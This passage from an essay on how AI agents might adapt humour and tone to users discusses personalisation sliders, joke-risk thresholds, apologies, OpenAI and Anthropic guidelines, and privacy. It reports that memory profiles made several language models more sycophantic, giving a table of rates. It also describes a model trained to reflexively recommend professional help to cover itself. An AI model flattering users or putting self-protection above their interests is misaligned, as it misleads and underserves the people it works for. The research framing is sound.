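Developers may create another problem if they train caution in as a rigid rule. Anthropic gives the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest. It worries that such a model could come to care more about covering itself than about the person. If that is right, a strict ban on jokes about death might also make a model more cautious when Ruth wants to talk plainly about her father. Anthropic describes this as its current understanding of training, and a ban on jokes could have a much weaker effect.

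### Letting users set the tone

In principle, explicit settings let an agent avoid guessing. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 60 people talk to a chatbot whose personality they could adjust with eight sliders, including ones for decency, vibrancy and subservience. Each person discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich and a difficult team project. They set all the sliders before each conversation and could then move one slider after each exchange.

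Many people changed their minds once they saw the replies. In the conversation about the nightmare, 63% of participants moved the sliders back and forth, for example by setting them high and then lowering them. One participant found it hard to imagine what all the sliders would do together. A quarter of the participants said their adjustments had little effect.

Some participants thought that a "more rough and honest" chatbot sounded more like a friend, while some complained that certain settings made it unpleasant or a little rude. The researchers cite participant 24 for both opinions. A person can like roughness in general and still dislike a particular rough reply, so an agent can't treat a slider position as consent to everything that position might produce.

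Participants trusted this chatbot more after the study (3.85 on a five-point scale) than they had trusted automated systems in general beforehand (3.57). The sliders may not have caused the difference, because no comparison group used a chatbot with a fixed personality. The researchers also paid people to spend an hour with the controls, whereas someone with a tax question may never open a settings page.

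None of the eight sliders was for humour, and a humour slider would have the same weakness as a single sensitivity score. If Owen set it to "dark", he could get jokes about his stammer along with the jokes about death he enjoys. A list of forbidden subjects would be more precise, but Owen would have to think of including stammering in advance and be willing to tell a company about it.

People changed the decency and engagement sliders least across the three conversations, which may be the most useful result for designers. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend guaranteeing both traits by default, along with readiness to help. They also suggest ready-made personalities as starting points, with finer controls for those who want them. A user could then pick a blunt agent in one click and correct it later.

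### Small steps and the user's lead

An agent can begin with a mild joke and go further only if the user joins in. Suppose it jokes to the user with the 26% risk that tax paperwork outlives everybody. If 40% of people who welcome jokes about death joke back, and 10% of people who object to them joke back out of politeness, the risk falls to 8% for users who joke back and rises to 35% for everyone else. If the agent tells the stronger joke only when the risk is below 10%, it would tell it to about a third of users with the same 26% starting risk.

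The policy fails if the agent treats silence as encouragement. Most people won't comment on a mild joke, so the agent would move up a step with nearly everyone. The policy also assumes that a mild joke does little damage, which may not be true for Ruth, who has just learned whose paperwork was left behind when he died. And a series of successful puns gives the agent no reason to think that a joke on a new subject will be safe.

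A stricter version is to follow the user's lead, so that the agent never raises a risky subject first or uses stronger language than the user has. In the earlier example, users who had made their own joke about death had only a 4% chance of objecting to one, well below the threshold. But only a fifth of the people who would have welcomed such jokes ever made one. The other four-fifths would never hear one from an agent that follows this rule, and some of them may be waiting for the agent to joke first.

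An agent that follows the user's lead must also avoid going further than the user. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT dice più parolacce* compares ChatGPT during the swearing episode of August 2026 to a mirror that slightly amplifies the user's way of talking. The comparison is based on users' impressions rather than measurements. To avoid the escalation described earlier, an agent should stay a little milder than the user. When Owen jokes about his stammer, it could respond to the joke with good humor and answer his question without adding its own joke about his speech.

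### Apologising well

Every policy will sometimes fail, so an agent also needs a way to respond when it has offended someone. McTernan's criticism of "only joking" suggests that the agent should name what it did, without arguing about whether the joke was offensive. If Ruth replies that her father has just died, the agent could write, "I made a joke about death while you were sorting out your father's papers. I'm sorry." The apology should be short so that Ruth doesn't feel obliged to reassure the agent. The agent should then finish answering her question and stop joking.

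A good apology hardly changes which jokes an agent should tell, because the agent can only apologise for offence it knows about. Suppose an apology halves the loss, from 9 to 4.5. If every offended user got one, the threshold would rise from 10% to 18%. But in the earlier example only a tenth of offended users complained, so the average loss falls only to 8.55 and the threshold rises to about 10.5%. Apologies are still worth getting right for the sake of the people who receive them.

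### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's Model Spec classifies the default against swearing as a "guideline", which context can override. OpenAI wants its models to drop a stricter "user-level" default only when explicitly asked. The company makes as many instructions as possible guidelines to avoid being paternalistic. It still writes defaults down because a model that worked out the right style from general principles each time would be less predictable.

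OpenAI (2025) had published the swearing guideline by February 2025, so it wasn't new in August 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the 18 August version added clarifications about teenagers and a section on what the model can and can't do.

OpenAI made larger changes on 29 October 2026, when it removed most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Infobae, OpenAI reasoned that the right style depends on a user's language, culture and individual preferences, and that the user's feedback and context are the evidence of those preferences. A new section covers how models should use context and memory. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found that context can still implicitly override guidelines. In his summary, the new advice is to use a person's history to adjust appropriately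 without overgeneralising from it.

These provisions specify which kinds of evidence a model should consider but not how much is enough. Owen's swearing at his printer is a contextual cue, but the model still has to decide whether it may swear back, and whether someone who swears at printers would also like a joke about his scan. The decision rule needs a probability and a ratio of loss to gain, and OpenAI has supplied neither. It could hardly write down a probability for every user, but it could say more about how bad it considers each kind of mistake.

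The examples in the new version don't settle such cases either. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should check once and order it if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask at all. By analogy, if Ruth had banned jokes about death and then asked for a light line for her father's eulogy, the agent should write it without reminding her of the ban. But in the original example Ruth, unlike the ChatGPT user, has stated no preference. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach a model little about difficult cases.

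OpenAI treats a user's opinions differently from their preferred style. Clubic reports that users who have called themselves committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view. But a joke can involve both style and opinion. If a user has complained about his landlord, a joke about landlords suits his taste but also takes his side in an argument about housing. A model could tell the joke because it fits his preferred style, or leave it out to avoid taking sides.

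Anthropic relies on judgement more openly. Its constitution for Claude says that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but Anthropic generally prefers good judgement because rules often fail in situations nobody anticipated. It considers rules most useful where mistakes are severe enough to make predictability critical. Most bad jokes aren't that serious, so this reasoning leaves humour largely to Claude's judgement, and Claude has the same limited evidence about Ruth as any other model.

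Neither company claims that its models always behave as it intends. Anthropic acknowledges that training is imperfect, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the October version.

### Should an agent adapt to the user at all?

The main argument for adapting is that Owen knows best what he enjoys. If he wants dark jokes and they affect nobody else, a company overrules his judgment of what he finds funny when it withholds them because other people dislike them. Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and it would be odd to make an exception for jokes. A fixed style isn't neutral either, since it favors users whose taste it matches.

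This argument is stronger when Owen has said what he likes than when an agent has guessed. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. If an agent concludes from three messages that Owen likes crude jokes, it hasn't deferred to him, because he never had a chance to disagree.

Other people's interests also limit how far an agent should adapt, as with the joke about Owen's colleague. Similarly, under OpenAI's version of October 2025, personalisation may not override any principle above the guideline level. A user's history could therefore lead ChatGPT to swear, but not to do anything that a higher-level principle prohibits.

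Personal adaptation reduces a user's privacy even when the jokes are good. To avoid hurting Owen, an agent would have to know about his stammer, his scan and his quarrel with his landlord, and anyone who wanted to hurt him could use the same information. Such a profile may not take long to build. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Peters and Matz in which language models inferred people's personality traits from conversations of only 15 turns. It also cites a study by Jones and colleagues, who adapted models to individuals' social media data and found that many participants called the results creepy, invasive or uncanny.

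OpenAI's October examples address one part of this problem, what a model reveals to other people. If a user has confided that she is pregnant and then asks for a message to colleagues about changing restaurants, ChatGPT should mention only dietary restrictions. If her friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, it should plan a birthday of ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety on the invitation. An agent that writes jokes for a party needs the same discretion, because a joke about Leo and sparkling water could reveal that he has stopped drinking.

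It is harder to decide what the agent should reveal to the user herself. In an example Infobae describes, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. Mowshowitz, however, summarises the advice on context as working the information in silently or naturally where possible. A model can easily do both with job offers. With Ruth, making the assumption visible would mean telling her that the agent left out a joke because her father died. A page where she could read and delete what the agent has stored would let her correct it without the agent bringing up his death in the middle of a tax question.

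### Drift towards agreement

Another objection is that an agent that learns to please a user may stop being honest with them. Jain and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Penn State University, tested whether language models become more sycophantic, meaning too agreeable or flattering, when they know about a user. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each.

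The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending by asking whether the writer had been wrong. They had adapted the accounts from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the writer had done anything wrong. Another language model scored the replies, and its scores matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

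Each model answered with no information about a user, with a student's past conversations, or with a short summary of those conversations, called a memory profile.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
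| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that this was partly due to the instruction to personalise that came with the profile, rather than the facts in it. Some of the rise in sycophancy had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations of similar length raised it by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini.

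The researchers also had two of the models explain political topics and asked the students how closely each explanation matched their own views. The match improved only when the model had accurately inferred the student's politics, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. An agent that understood Owen better might therefore also be more likely to tell him what he wants to hear.

The study covered advice and politics rather than humour, its participants were a small group of students, and the models it tested are no longer new. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, which suggests that memory doesn't have to make a model more agreeable. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain tells Zewe that there are many ways to personalise models without this effect. The researchers suggest that developers build models that detect excessive agreement and pick out the relevant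 details from memory. They also suggest letting users turn personalisation down during a long conversation.

An agent may mistakenly come to treat Owen's taste in jokes as a standard for what everyone finds funny or acceptable. Suppose he is writing a best man's speech and wants to include a joke about the bride's first husband. The agent can discuss it in the dry, profane style Owen likes, but it should still tell him to cut the joke if the bride's children will be at the front table.
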